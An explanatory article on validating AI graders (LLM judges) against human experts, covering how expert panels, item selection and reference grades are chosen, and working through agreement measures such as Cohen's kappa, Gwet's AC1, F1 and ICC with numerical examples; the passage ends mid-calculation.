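# Validating AI graders against human experts, and how the comparison can mislead

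## What it means to validate an AI grader against experts

An AI grader, also called an LLM judge or an autograder, is a language model that grades work by people or other models. Teams use one when there is no answer key and a simple program can't check the result, as with an essay, a piece of medical advice, or a repository of research code. To validate the grader against experts, a team has people with professional knowledge of the subject grade some of the same work, then checks how closely the model's grades match theirs. If the match looks good, the team lets the model grade the rest alone.

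A grader assesses one thing at a time, called an item, usually against a set of written criteria, called a rubric. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents to reproduce the findings of 20 machine-learning papers by writing the code from scratch. Each paper has its own rubric, arranged as a tree. The top of the tree is a broad aim, such as reproducing the paper's core contributions, and the branches end in narrow criteria that a submission either passes or fails. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these narrow criteria. One, for example, is that the recorded scores show a forecasting method doing worse without a particular term. For each criterion, the AI grader receives the paper, the rubric, the criterion and the ten files it has ranked as most relevant, and it returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. Weighted averages up the tree then combine these grades into a single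 percentage. An item here is one criterion applied to one submission, so the percentage typically combines hundreds of separate grades.

The simplest grade is pass or fail. Many AI graders instead give a score on a scale, such as 1 to 10 for a chatbot's reply. Others read two outputs and choose the better one or declare a tie. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared these last two methods in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Choosing requires much more grading as systems are added, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Scoring avoids that problem, but it can miss a small difference between two answers, and the scores may shift if the team changes the grader model.

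Teams want AI graders mainly because expert time is scarce. For *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI gave AI models tasks from 44 occupations and asked professionals in each occupation to compare the results with a human expert's work. Each comparison took over an hour on average. With 220 tasks, three outputs per task and three graders per output, each model needed 1,980 comparisons. At an hour apiece, that is about one person's working year, though experts could rank several pieces of work together, so the real total may be lower. In PaperBench, grading one submission by hand took tens of hours, while the AI grader cost about $66. The grading also has to be repeated for every new model.

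### The inference in four steps

The argument for trusting an AI grader nearly always runs like this:

1. Experts grade a sample of items.
2. The AI grader grades the same sample.
3. The two sets of grades agree.
4. So the team can trust the AI grader's grades on other items.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) carries out the first three steps with some care. Its validation sample contained 159 randomly drawn items, three for each of 53 diseases or conditions. Three senior physicians who had not helped write the rubrics judged whether each answer met each criterion. They did not see one another's grades or the AI grader's. The AI grader judged the same criteria from the same inputs, and the researchers calculated how well its judgments matched the physicians'.

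Using the physicians' grades as the standard (the reference grades) assumes that those grades are right, or at least as right as anyone can get them. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that this assumption is often false in text evaluation. Earlier reviews had found vague instructions to human graders and undefined criteria. The quality of the resulting grades is unknown, so matching them doesn't show that an AI grader grades well.

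Even when an AI grades the same sample as the human experts, it often does a different task, although the comparison assumes the tasks are the same. SummEval, a set of news summaries with human grades, is often used to test AI graders. Its human graders rated fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries side by side. Chehbouni and colleagues found later papers that asked the AI for a score from 1 to 3, a score from 1 to 100, or a choice between two summaries. One of those papers gave no definition of fluency, and another made up its own. All of them compared the AI's results with the original human grades.

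An agreement rate of 70% might be excellent or dismal, depending on how often two experts give the same grade and how often two people would if they guessed. Calling a rate good enough therefore assumes that the comparison is fair and that a bad grader would have scored visibly lower. Starace and colleagues called their AI grader a "reasonable stand-in" for a human because it had an F1 score of 0.83, while random grading scored 0.49. (F1 combines the share of a grader's passes that are correct with the share of true passes it finds.) Beating random grading by that margin is real evidence for that claim, but it doesn't by itself show how a second expert would have scored.

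The last step matters most because it is the reason for the other three. It assumes that the new items resemble the sample in the ways that affect the grader's performance. In the clinical benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote all 159 answers, so anyone who uses the grader on another model's answers is assuming that the change of model makes no difference.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to grade the medical content of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results. The grader's prompt and settings came from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics by physicians, and the study checked the grader on 3,000 HealthBench entries that physicians had already graded. It scored 0.707 on a version of F1, almost the same as the 0.709 reported in HealthBench's own paper. GPT-4.1 then graded 3,474 Overviews on 41,180 criteria. But the physicians had graded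 chatbot replies rather than search summaries, and they had used only 34 general criteria, which HealthBench shares across many conversations. Of the criteria for the Overviews, 85% applied to one specific conversation each. The grader may do just as well on those, but the check could not have detected it if the grader did worse.

### Reliability, agreement and validity

Suppose a program grades school essays by counting words. Its reliability is perfect, because it always gives the same essay the same grade. If the stronger writers in a class also tend to write more, its grades will agree closely with the teacher's. But its validity, meaning whether the grade measures what it is meant to measure, is close to zero, since a pupil can get top marks by pasting in the same paragraph four times.

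The example only slightly exaggerates the flaws of real products. Automated essay scoring goes back to Project Essay Grade in 1966, and according to Les Perelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, its advocates first defended it by showing that the programs closely replicated human graders' scores. That evidence proved insufficient. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* describes a program that writes incoherent essays full of the surface features such systems measure, and several of the systems gave these essays high scores.

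*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to think some of this carries over to language models, even though they read far more than word counts. The study edited scientific claims, changing either only the wording or the substance, so that the claim went further than its evidence allowed. Across seven AI graders, the verdict stayed the same after 94.5% of the wording edits, but it changed after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. As the paper points out, a grader can be consistent without responding to what it is supposed to measure.

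An AI grader can also answer the wrong question correctly. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, withdrew an earlier claim for this reason. In the study, teams of AI agents planned trips together, with one agent working from the wrong destination. An AI grader flagged any statement that contradicted the facts, and it flagged far more of them when the agents could read each other's messages. This seemed to show that errors spread from agent to agent. But in a later run, most of the flagged statements from the other agents were appropriate reports that a teammate had the wrong city. Three AI graders from different vendors reproduced most of the increase when they counted every mention of a wrong fact. When they counted only wrong facts that an agent asserted as its own, the increase was indistinguishable from zero. Adding more graders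 with the original question would only have made the mistaken conclusion look better supported. No human grades yet support either count, so the evidence so far is agreement among AI graders.

Agreement with experts is therefore limited evidence of validity. Measurement theorists call it convergent validity, which means that a new measure tracks an older, accepted one. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how researchers use AI graders and found that the typical project stops after this one check, usually a correlation with some reference measure.

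### How agreement became the usual justification

The modern version of the argument dates from the 2023 MT-Bench paper by Zheng and colleagues. They wanted to compare chatbots by how much people liked the answers, but described human evaluation as "exceptionally slow and costly". Six chatbots answered MT-Bench's 80 questions, each of which has a follow-up, and 58 people cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. Zheng and colleagues counted these people as experts, though most were graduate students and the questions ranged from travel writing to mathematics. GPT-4 then judged the same pairs.

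Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. The paper concluded that strong AI graders reach over 80% agreement with humans, the same level as between humans. With ties included, the figures for the opening questions drop to 66% and 63%, partly because there are three possible verdicts instead of two, and partly because hard cases are often judged to be ties. (*Rating Roulette* (2025) later found much lower figures on MT-Bench after correcting for chance.) Agreement also depended on which chatbots were compared. GPT-4 and the human voters agreed about 70% of the time when two chatbots were about equally good, and nearly always when one was far better. Almost any grader would therefore have agreed closely with humans on a benchmark made up mostly of uneven pairs.

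Chen and colleagues built simple predictors that use only the surface form of the two answers, and these reproduced 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes. A grader could therefore get a good part of the way to human-level agreement without understanding either answer, although this does not show that GPT-4 was judging by surface form.

Even so, the comparison became a template. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports that its AI graders agreed with five experts about as well as the experts agreed among themselves, and cites this as support for using the graders on the whole benchmark. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) makes the same case from ten pairs of research reports, each judged by five people. Its AI grader matched an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts matched each other 58% of the time. With only ten pairs, though, the 95% confidence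 interval for the 68% is 54% to 80%, so the grader could be no better than a typical expert, or slightly worse.

*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. By 2025, AI graders appeared in 46% of the papers and human evaluation in 43%. Of the 679 papers from the whole period that used an AI grader, 254 (37%) compared it with human grades.

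The broadest early test suggests that a few thorough validations can't cover everyone else. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) ran 11 models on 20 datasets with existing human grades, covering tasks from translation to medical safety. Agreement varied widely by task. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, GPT-4o scored 0.84 on one test of following instructions and −0.24, worse than chance, on one about the safety of conversations. No model was best at everything. Where the grades were scores on a scale, every model also tracked non-experts more closely than experts. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts rely on surface features that language models pick up easily, while experts apply stricter standards from their own field. If so, a grader could do well in a validation with graduate students and still make errors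 that specialists would catch.

Those models are old now, and newer ones may agree with people more often, but it isn't clear that the unevenness has gone away. In 70 papers that Yang and colleagues had people read closely, AI graders tracked human judgments of overall quality fairly well, but the typical correlation for fluency and for coherence was around 0.4 or lower. Bavaresco and colleagues recommend validating an AI grader separately for each task. They also warn that people and models may agree because they share the same biases, which more validation cannot rule out.

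When an AI grader's figure comes out near the human one, the comparison directly establishes only that the two sets of grades looked alike on one sample. The AI's assessments could still be worse than the experts' if any of the assumptions behind the four steps is wrong. The team running the comparison usually hopes to pay for fewer experts, or none, so it can easily take the result as proof that the AI's assessments are as good as the experts', and it has little incentive to check the assumptions.

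## Choosing the experts, the items and the reference grade

Before it can compare grades, a team has to choose its experts, its items and a way of combining several expert grades into one reference grade. These choices can greatly change the measured agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used AI graders on health-related work. Across 13 of them, raw agreement (the share of items on which the AI grader and the experts gave the same grade) ranged from 0.66 to 0.96, with a median of 0.83.

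Some of that spread comes from the tasks. The lowest figure was for linking biomedical terms under four possible labels, and the highest was for scoring multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines. But one study, using the same AI grader and the same four experts, got 0.83 when it counted a match with at least one expert and 0.51 when it counted a match with the majority.

### Who counts as an expert

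*A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* (Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, 2025) compared GPT-4's judgments with those of medical experts and lay readers. GPT-4 read pairs of summaries of medical questions, answers and consultations, and either chose the better summary or declared a tie. Four medical experts did the same for 246 pairs. Two people with no medical training jointly judged the pairs from the three datasets with the simpler texts. On those pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the lay readers 64% of the time and with the experts' majority 51% of the time. The experts and the lay readers agreed only 38% of the time.

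The gap between the 64% and the 51% may not be entirely about expertise, because their confidence intervals overlap and two people reaching a decision through discussion is a different procedure from four people voting. The gap does fit Bavaresco and colleagues' finding that models track non-experts more closely than experts when the grades are scores.

A useful test when choosing experts is whether they would notice the errors that matter. Lay readers in Chen and colleagues' study reported trouble spotting factual mistakes in the longer documents, so the comparison excludes those documents. Professionals have the same problem outside their field. A cardiologist may be no better than a careful layperson at checking a statistical method, and a doctorate in machine learning is little help in checking a drug dose. A team can test for this with little effort by including a few answers with known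 errors in a trial round.

### How many experts should grade each item

One expert per item is not enough, because experts often disagree. The largest set of evidence comes from the medical benchmark HealthBench. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 pass-or-fail judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

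Borgohain and Mariathas tested whether some physicians are stricter than others by fitting a statistical model to the variance in the grades. The model associated 2.4% of the variance with the physician and 15.8% with the criterion, leaving 81.8% unexplained. They also identified seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, and removing their votes lowered the rate of disagreement by 0.06 percentage points.

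The unexplained 81.8% includes ordinary differences between answers as well as disagreement between physicians, because the model has no term for the individual case. Some answers meet a criterion and others don't, which adds variance even when the physicians agree perfectly about which is which. The two can be roughly separated using the paper's other figures. With pass-or-fail grades, the variance between two people grading the same case is on average half the probability that they disagree, or about 0.11 here. The total variance is 0.18. Disagreement about the same case therefore makes up around 60% of the total variance, and more than a quarter of the 81.8% is probably better and worse answers getting different grades.

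Even so, 60% is a lot. If only one physician grades each item, the reference grade on a difficult item depends heavily on which physician that is, and removing the harsh graders would hardly help.

If only two experts grade each item, they can't settle a disagreement by majority. In HealthBench, 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders, so nearly every dispute is one against one. Three is the smallest panel that always produces a majority on a pass-or-fail item. A team can get the same majority with fewer grades by asking for the third only when the first two differ, since a third vote can't overturn two that agree. At HealthBench's rate of disagreement, 100 items would need about 223 grades instead of 300. But the team then never learns how often a third expert would have dissented from an agreed pair. It will need that rate later to compare the AI grader with the experts, so it should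 still send a random portion of the items to all three.

A few items should also go to the same expert twice, some weeks apart. No physician in HealthBench graded the same case twice, so nobody can tell how much of the disagreement comes from individual physicians being inconsistent. It could be a large share. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline category of abnormal cells, the pathologists agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

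### Independent grades

Agreement among three experts is evidence for a grade only if each of them reached it independently. An expert who has seen a colleague's grade may adopt it, which raises agreement without adding information. If experts have seen the AI's grade, they may adopt that instead, and the validation then partly compares the AI with itself.

Chen and colleagues had their experts work independently from the same written guidelines. They hid which model had written each summary and randomised the order of the two summaries, so that neither a model's reputation nor a summary's position could affect the choice. Experts could decline to judge a pair if it was ambiguous or outside their field. Only 4 of the original 250 pairs dropped out, so this made little difference. Dropping a larger share would matter, because the items that experts decline are likely to be hard, and the AI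 grader will still have to grade items like them. The write-up should therefore include the number of dropped items.

### Which items to include

Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed about borderline ones. They estimated the quality of the answers from the share of physicians' grades that were passes. Physicians disagreed on only 1.9% of cases where nearly every grade was a pass, and on 38.5% where fewer than half were. The fitted curve of disagreement against quality rises and then falls. Part of this pattern is mechanical, because there can't be many disagreements about an answer that almost everybody passes. When the researchers left each case out of its own quality estimate, the pattern remained but explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

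Easy items can hide a bad grader. Suppose two AI graders each match the experts on 98% of easy items. On borderline items, one matches them 80% of the time, and the other guesses and matches them 50% of the time. If 90% of the sample is easy, the two graders score 96% and 93%. In a sample of 200 items, that is a difference of six items, which a team could reasonably attribute to chance. If only half the sample is easy, they score 89% and 74%.

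Teams can end up with easy items without meaning to. They may take answers from one excellent model and one poor one, so that most items are obviously good or obviously bad. They may choose examples that illustrate the rubric well. Or they may discard the items on which the experts disagreed, on the grounds that these have no reliable reference grade, but this removes the items on which graders differ most.

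The number of borderline items needed depends on what the grader is for. A random sample of the work the grader will face gives an unbiased estimate of its average performance on that work. If the team wants to use the grader to compare two models of similar quality, the borderline answers will decide the result, and a random sample may contain too few of them. The team can then add extra borderline items, report the results on them separately, and weight borderline and other items by their natural proportions when calculating the overall figure. Without the weighting, the overall figure would reflect the mix of items in the validation set rather than the mix the grader will face.

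A team that cares about a rare error also has to collect examples of it deliberately. Chen and colleagues also tested whether their system could detect hallucinations, here meaning false medical statements in a summary. It was 93% accurate on 100 summaries of patients' questions, but only 10 of the summaries contained a hallucination. The system raised no false alarms, so all seven of its mistakes were misses, and it caught only three of the ten hallucinations. The paper gives the sensitivity as 65%, but that is an average of the 30% of hallucinations the system caught and the 100% of clean summaries it correctly left alone. Ten examples are also too few to say whether the true detection rate is nearer 10% or 60%.

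Borderline items are hard to identify in advance. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict which cases physicians would disagree on, using the length of the answer, the wording of the criterion and similar features. The predictions scored 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A second attempt used embeddings, which are numerical representations of a text's meaning, and did no better than guessing. At least on this kind of material, a team probably has to run a pilot in which several experts grade each item to find where they disagree.

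The pilot may also reveal items that need repair. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of HealthBench's conversations by the kind of uncertainty in them. The disagreement rate was 28.0% where information was missing or the question was unclear, 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain, and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Physicians apparently find it harder to agree on a grade when facts such as the patient's age are missing than when medicine hasn't settled the question. Adding the missing facts might therefore help more than adding another expert. It won't remove all the disagreement, because these labels explained only 3.4% of the variation in it. And if real users leave out the same facts, the repaired items will be easier than the questions those users ask.

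### When more than one grade is defensible

Some disagreements about a grade remain even when every expert has read carefully and has all the facts. Suppose a source says that 52% of patients improved, and a summary says that "most patients" did. The same expert could reasonably grade the summary as faithful or unfaithful to the source. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) found that requiring a single grade for items like this can lead a team to select the wrong AI grader.

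An expert first decides whether only a pass, only a fail, or either grade would be acceptable. The form allows only one grade, so an expert who would accept either has to break the tie, perhaps by failing anything doubtful. The AI grader goes through something similar but may break ties differently. The team sees only the final grades, so it can't tell whether the expert and the AI grader disagree about the item or only differ in how they break ties.

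In a made-up set of 100 summaries, 60 have only one defensible grade, and the experts and both AI graders give it. On the other 40, the experts would accept either a pass or a fail, but choose a fail if they must pick one. Grader A would also accept either, but chooses a pass. Grader B accepts only a fail. When each item gets one grade, A agrees with the experts 60% of the time and B agrees 100% of the time, even though A accepts exactly the same grades as the experts on every item. If the team then uses B to count the summaries that an expert could reasonably pass, the count will be 40 too low.

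Guerdan and colleagues write this as an equation. For a given item, let θ be the distribution of the sets of grades that raters would accept after careful thought. A matrix E adds the raters' slips, and a matrix F turns each set into a single choice. The choices that the team observes are

O = F(Eθ).

Many different values of θ can produce the same O. If 70% of raters choose "fail", it may be that 70% think only a fail is acceptable, or that nearly everyone would accept either grade but most lean towards a fail. Collecting more single choices will not show which explanation is right.

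Their alternative is to have raters mark every grade they find reasonable, which they call a response set. For each item, the team then calculates the share of raters who included each grade. These shares can add up to more than 100%. For example, 60% of the experts might accept a pass and 90% a fail. The AI grader answers in the same format over repeated runs. Its error on an item is the sum of the squared differences between its shares and the experts' shares for each grade, and the team averages this error over all items. If the AI grader accepted a pass in 50% of its runs and a fail in all of them, its error on this item would be 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02.

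The experiments covered 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. For each measure of agreement, the researchers took the top-ranked model and tested how well it decided which outputs to block and how well it estimated what share of outputs have some property. Models selected by the usual single-grade measures performed up to 31% worse than models selected with response sets.

An earlier version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, reports results for eight models. When the models graded the fluency of news summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo came first on one single-grade measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most accurate estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have increased the error in that estimate by 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. But on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, choosing by Cohen's kappa, a standard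 single-grade measure, led to the right model.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect. First, the datasets contained only single human grades, so Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate the human response sets. They assumed a probability that a rater who chose the negative grade would also have accepted the positive one, and varied it over the range they had measured in the models. Until that probability reached about 0.2 to 0.3, the best single-grade measure did nearly as well as response sets. Nobody knows what this probability is for real experts. Second, they defined success at the two jobs in terms of response sets, which favors a measure based on response sets. The experiments are good evidence that single grades can mislead, but they don't show how often this happens in practice.

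Guerdan and colleagues first recommend removing the ambiguity from the task, which takes the least effort. The form can offer a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option, or the instructions can tell raters what to do when they are unsure. Where that isn't possible, they recommend response sets, which take raters more effort and don't work for a continuous scale such as 1 to 100. A team that already has single grades doesn't need to start again, because in the simulations, adding about 100 ratings that recorded both the single choice and the response set worked almost as well as having response sets for everything.

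### Turning several grades into one

Most teams still end up with several experts' grades for each item and need a rule for turning them into one reference grade. The choice of rule matters a lot, as the figures of 0.83 and 0.51 show. In Chen and colleagues' study, all four experts agreed on only 19% of the pairs, and at least three agreed on 54%. When experts are this divided, it isn't hard to match at least one of them. Given how their votes split, a grader that picked at random among the three options would have matched at least one expert 60% to 76% of the time and the majority about a third of the time. The 0.83 for matching at least one expert is therefore less impressive than it looks, and the 0.51 for matching the majority is somewhat better than it looks.

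Matching at least one expert is too lenient a standard for a headline figure, but it is useful for finding errors. On seven pairs, GPT-4 preferred a summary that none of the four experts chose, often because it had overlooked a subtle clinical difference. Anyone improving the grader should read those cases first.

A majority vote makes sense when an item has a right answer and experts miss it only through occasional mistakes. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. An AI grader scored against this more reliable grade has a statistical advantage over one expert scored against another. A majority vote doesn't help if the experts share a misunderstanding, or if they disagree because they hold different standards, in which case a different panel might have reversed the result.

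An even number of experts causes a further problem. When the four experts split two against two, the majority rule recorded a tie. On 12 of the 246 pairs, the experts split this way and GPT-4's grade was a tie. The majority rule counts these pairs as agreement, though none of the experts had chosen a tie.

For scores on a scale, the median, like a majority vote, limits the influence of a single odd score. If three experts give 2, 4 and 5, the median is 4, and it would still be 4 if the lowest score were 1, whereas the mean would fall. The median is a fair summary when most of the scores lie close together. But when four experts give 1, 1, 5 and 5, the median is 3, a grade that no expert gave and that an AI grader can match by defaulting to the middle of the scale. With only two experts, the median equals the mean, so it offers no protection against an odd score.

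Discussion is the best method when somebody has probably missed something. Chen and colleagues used it for the hallucination labels, where four annotators reviewed the summaries together and talked through their disagreements. One person can usually point to a sentence that settles whether a summary contradicts its source. Discussion is harder to defend for tone or helpfulness, because the most senior or most stubborn person may win and the record will still show a consensus. In either case, the experts should grade alone first and the team should keep those grades, because grades agreed on in a meeting can't show how often the experts would have agreed without it.

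The remaining option is to keep all the grades and treat the reference as a distribution, such as 60% of experts passing an answer and 40% failing it. This is the right choice when informed experts still disagree after understanding the item. Borgohain and Mariathas favour it because it distinguishes a wrong grade from one that agrees with a minority of physicians. It also costs more, because a useful distribution takes perhaps five or more experts per item. With two experts, the only possible shares are 0%, 50% and 100%.

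A team that keeps the full distribution of expert grades can put off choosing a single grade, but many uses eventually require one. A filter, for example, has to block a reply or let it through. The makers of Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments, count a comment as toxic if at least half of the raters said so, and Guerdan and colleagues call such a cutoff a policy decision. For advice on drug doses, a team might sensibly fail an answer that even one physician in five thought dangerous. The team should choose its rule before it sees the AI's grades. Otherwise, it can try several rules and report the one that gives the best agreement.

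## Calculating agreement

Once every item has a reference grade, the team can calculate how well the AI grader's grades match the experts'. There are many ways to do this, and they can give very different results for the same grades. Suppose the experts fail 10 of 100 answers. The AI grader fails 2 of those 10, along with 2 that the experts passed.

| | AI fails | AI passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
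| Experts fail | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Experts pass | 2 | 88 | 90 |
| Total | 4 | 96 | 100 |

### Pass-or-fail grades

The AI grader and the expert both passed 88 of the 100 answers and both failed 2, so their raw agreement, the share of matching grades, is (2 + 88) / 100 = 90%. A program that passed every answer without reading it would also get 90%, because the expert passed 90 of the answers.

Cohen's kappa allows for this. It compares the raw agreement with the agreement to expect if both graders kept their own pass rates but gave out their grades at random:

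kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The experts fail 10% of the answers and the AI grader fails 4%. By chance, both would fail 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.4% of the answers and both would pass 0.90 × 0.96 = 86.4%, so chance agreement is 86.8%. Observed agreement is 90%, so kappa is (0.900 − 0.868) / (1 − 0.868) = 0.032 / 0.132, or about 0.24. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, so the AI grader achieves about a quarter of the possible improvement over chance.

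Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / chance disagreement)

Alpha calculates chance disagreement by pooling all 200 grades, 14 fails and 186 passes, and finding the probability that two drawn at random differ, which is 2 × 14 × 186 / (200 × 199) = 0.131. The observed disagreement is 0.10, so alpha is 1 − 0.10 / 0.131, or about 0.24 again. With two graders and no missing grades, alpha rarely differs much from kappa. It is more useful when there are several graders or some of them skipped items, and it can also handle scores on a scale if the team defines how far apart two scores are.

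Gwet's AC1, named after the statistician Kilem Gwet, has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. Gwet assumed that graders guess only on some items, and he estimated how many from how evenly the grades split. If nearly every grade is a pass, AC1 treats guessing as rare. For pass-or-fail grades, with f as the average of the two graders' fail rates, the estimate is

chance agreement = 2 × f × (1 − f)

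Here f is 7%, so chance agreement is 2 × 0.07 × 0.93 = 0.130, and AC1 is (0.900 − 0.130) / (1 − 0.130), or about 0.89. Chance agreement is 87% under kappa and 13% under AC1, which entirely explains why kappa is 0.24 and AC1 is 0.89.

Balanced accuracy takes the experts' grades as correct. It averages the share of the experts' fails that the AI grader also failed and the share of their passes that it also passed. If the AI grader matches 2 of the experts' 10 fails and 88 of their 90 passes, its balanced accuracy is (2/10 + 88/90) / 2 = (0.20 + 0.98) / 2, or about 0.59. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, however rare the failures are.

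F1 needs a choice of which grade to look for. If that grade is "fail", precision is the share of the AI grader's fails that the experts also failed (2 of 4, or 50%), and recall is the share of the experts' fails that it caught (2 of 10, or 20%). F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 here is 0.29. If the grade to look for is "pass", F1 on the same table is 0.95. Some papers average the two, which gives 0.62. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper says which grade it was calculated for.

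It helps to run the same calculations for two other graders. One passes every answer. The other is stricter and catches 8 of the 10 failures, but it also wrongly fails 8 good answers.

| | Example grader | Passes everything | Stricter grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.24 | −0.05 | 0.56 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
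| Balanced accuracy | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| F1 for "pass" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| F1 for "fail" | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Recall of failures | 20% | 0% | 80% |

Raw agreement doesn't distinguish the three graders, and the most useful one scores lowest on AC1 and on the F1 for "pass". Some people defend AC1 because kappa can look unfairly low when almost everything passes. Two careful graders who differ on a few borderline answers may get a poor kappa because there were hardly any failures to agree about. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. AC1 describes reasonably well how often two such graders will give the same grade, but it is very weak evidence that either of them can find a failure.

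If the team is looking for failures, the most important measure is recall, which is 20%. If the team uses the AI grader as a filter and has experts read only the answers it fails, the experts will read four answers, two of them bad, and miss the other eight bad answers. Precision is the next most important measure, because it determines how much of the experts' reading is wasted. With only ten bad answers in the sample, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 6% to 51%.

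### Scores on a scale

When grades are levels or numbers, a miss can be small or large. Weighted kappa gives each pair of grades a penalty that grows with the distance between them:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty / average penalty expected by chance)

Weighted kappa usually penalizes a disagreement by the squared distance between the two grades, so a difference of one level counts as 1, two levels as 4 and three levels as 9. On a scale with only two grades, weighted and ordinary kappa are the same.

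*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* shows how much the result can depend on the measure of agreement. One of its AI graders scored how much of a hidden equation a model had recovered, on five levels from 0 to 1. It matched the majority grade of five experts exactly on 66.7% of 135 items and came within one level on 98.5%, with a weighted kappa of 0.84. Another grader, which checked whether proposed laws met pass-or-fail criteria, had a raw agreement of 92% and an ordinary kappa of 0.82. The first grader had much lower raw agreement but a slightly higher kappa, although weighted and unweighted kappas aren't really comparable.

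The weighted kappa of 0.84 depends on how widely the scores in the sample varied, as well as on the misses. Of the 135 items, 43 were off by one level and 2 by more. If those two were each off by two levels, the average penalty was (43 × 1 + 2 × 4) / 135 = 0.38, and a kappa of 0.84 implies that the penalty expected by chance was about 2.4. It was that large because the scores varied widely, partly because the researchers had spread the items evenly over the levels the AI grader had given. If the scores had varied half as much, the expected penalty would have been a quarter as large, about 0.6, and the same 45 misses would have produced a kappa of about 0.36. The paper states that its figures describe this balanced sample rather than the benchmark's ordinary output.

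For numerical scores, the usual choice is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It splits the variance in the scores into three parts. Some of it comes from real differences between items, some from graders who are harsher or more generous than others, and the rest is left over. For a single grader,

ICC = item variance / (item variance + grader variance + leftover variance)

If the scores are averages over k graders, the last two terms are divided by k, so the ICC of an average is higher than that of one grader.

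Correlations are more common in papers but answer a narrower question. Pearson's correlation is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it measures how well a straight line relates them. Spearman's correlation is Pearson's correlation calculated on ranks. If no two items tie, and d is the difference between an item's two ranks, it simplifies to

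Spearman = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Kendall's correlation takes the number of item pairs that both graders put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides the result by the total number of pairs, with an adjustment for ties.

None of these correlations changes if a grader adds the same number of points to every score. Suppose experts give five answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 10, and the AI grader gives them 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. All three correlations are 1. The item variance is 2.5, the grader variance is 4.5 and there is no residual variance, so the ICC is 2.5 / 7, or about 0.36. If the AI grader added one point instead of three, the ICC would be 0.83. The extra points may not matter to a team that wants to rank essays, but they will matter to a team with a pass mark of 5.

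| Measure | Suits | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Any set of categories | Chance, and the size of a miss |
| Cohen's kappa | Two graders, unordered categories | Whether the AI grader is too strict or too lenient |
| Weighted kappa | Two graders, ordered levels | The direction of the misses |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Several graders, missing grades, most scales | Which grader is out of line |
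| Gwet's AC1 | Categories that split very unevenly | Whether the grader can find the rare grade |
| ICC | Numerical scores | Whether a low value comes from large errors or from similar items |
| Rank correlation | Rankings | Generosity, and the size of the gaps between scores |
| F1 for "fail" | Pass-or-fail grades where failures matter | Answers that both graders pass |
| Balanced accuracy | Pass-or-fail grades with a trusted reference | How rare failures are, and so how many alarms are false |

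### Five correlations that are one number

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, point out that five measures are always equal on pass-or-fail grades: Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient. Papers sometimes report several of these together, which makes one result look like several pieces of evidence.

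Phi and the Matthews coefficient are simply Pearson's correlation written for a two-by-two table. With a fail counted as 1 and a pass as 0, the example gives

phi = (2 × 88 − 8 × 2) / √(10 × 90 × 4 × 96) = 160 / 588 = 0.27

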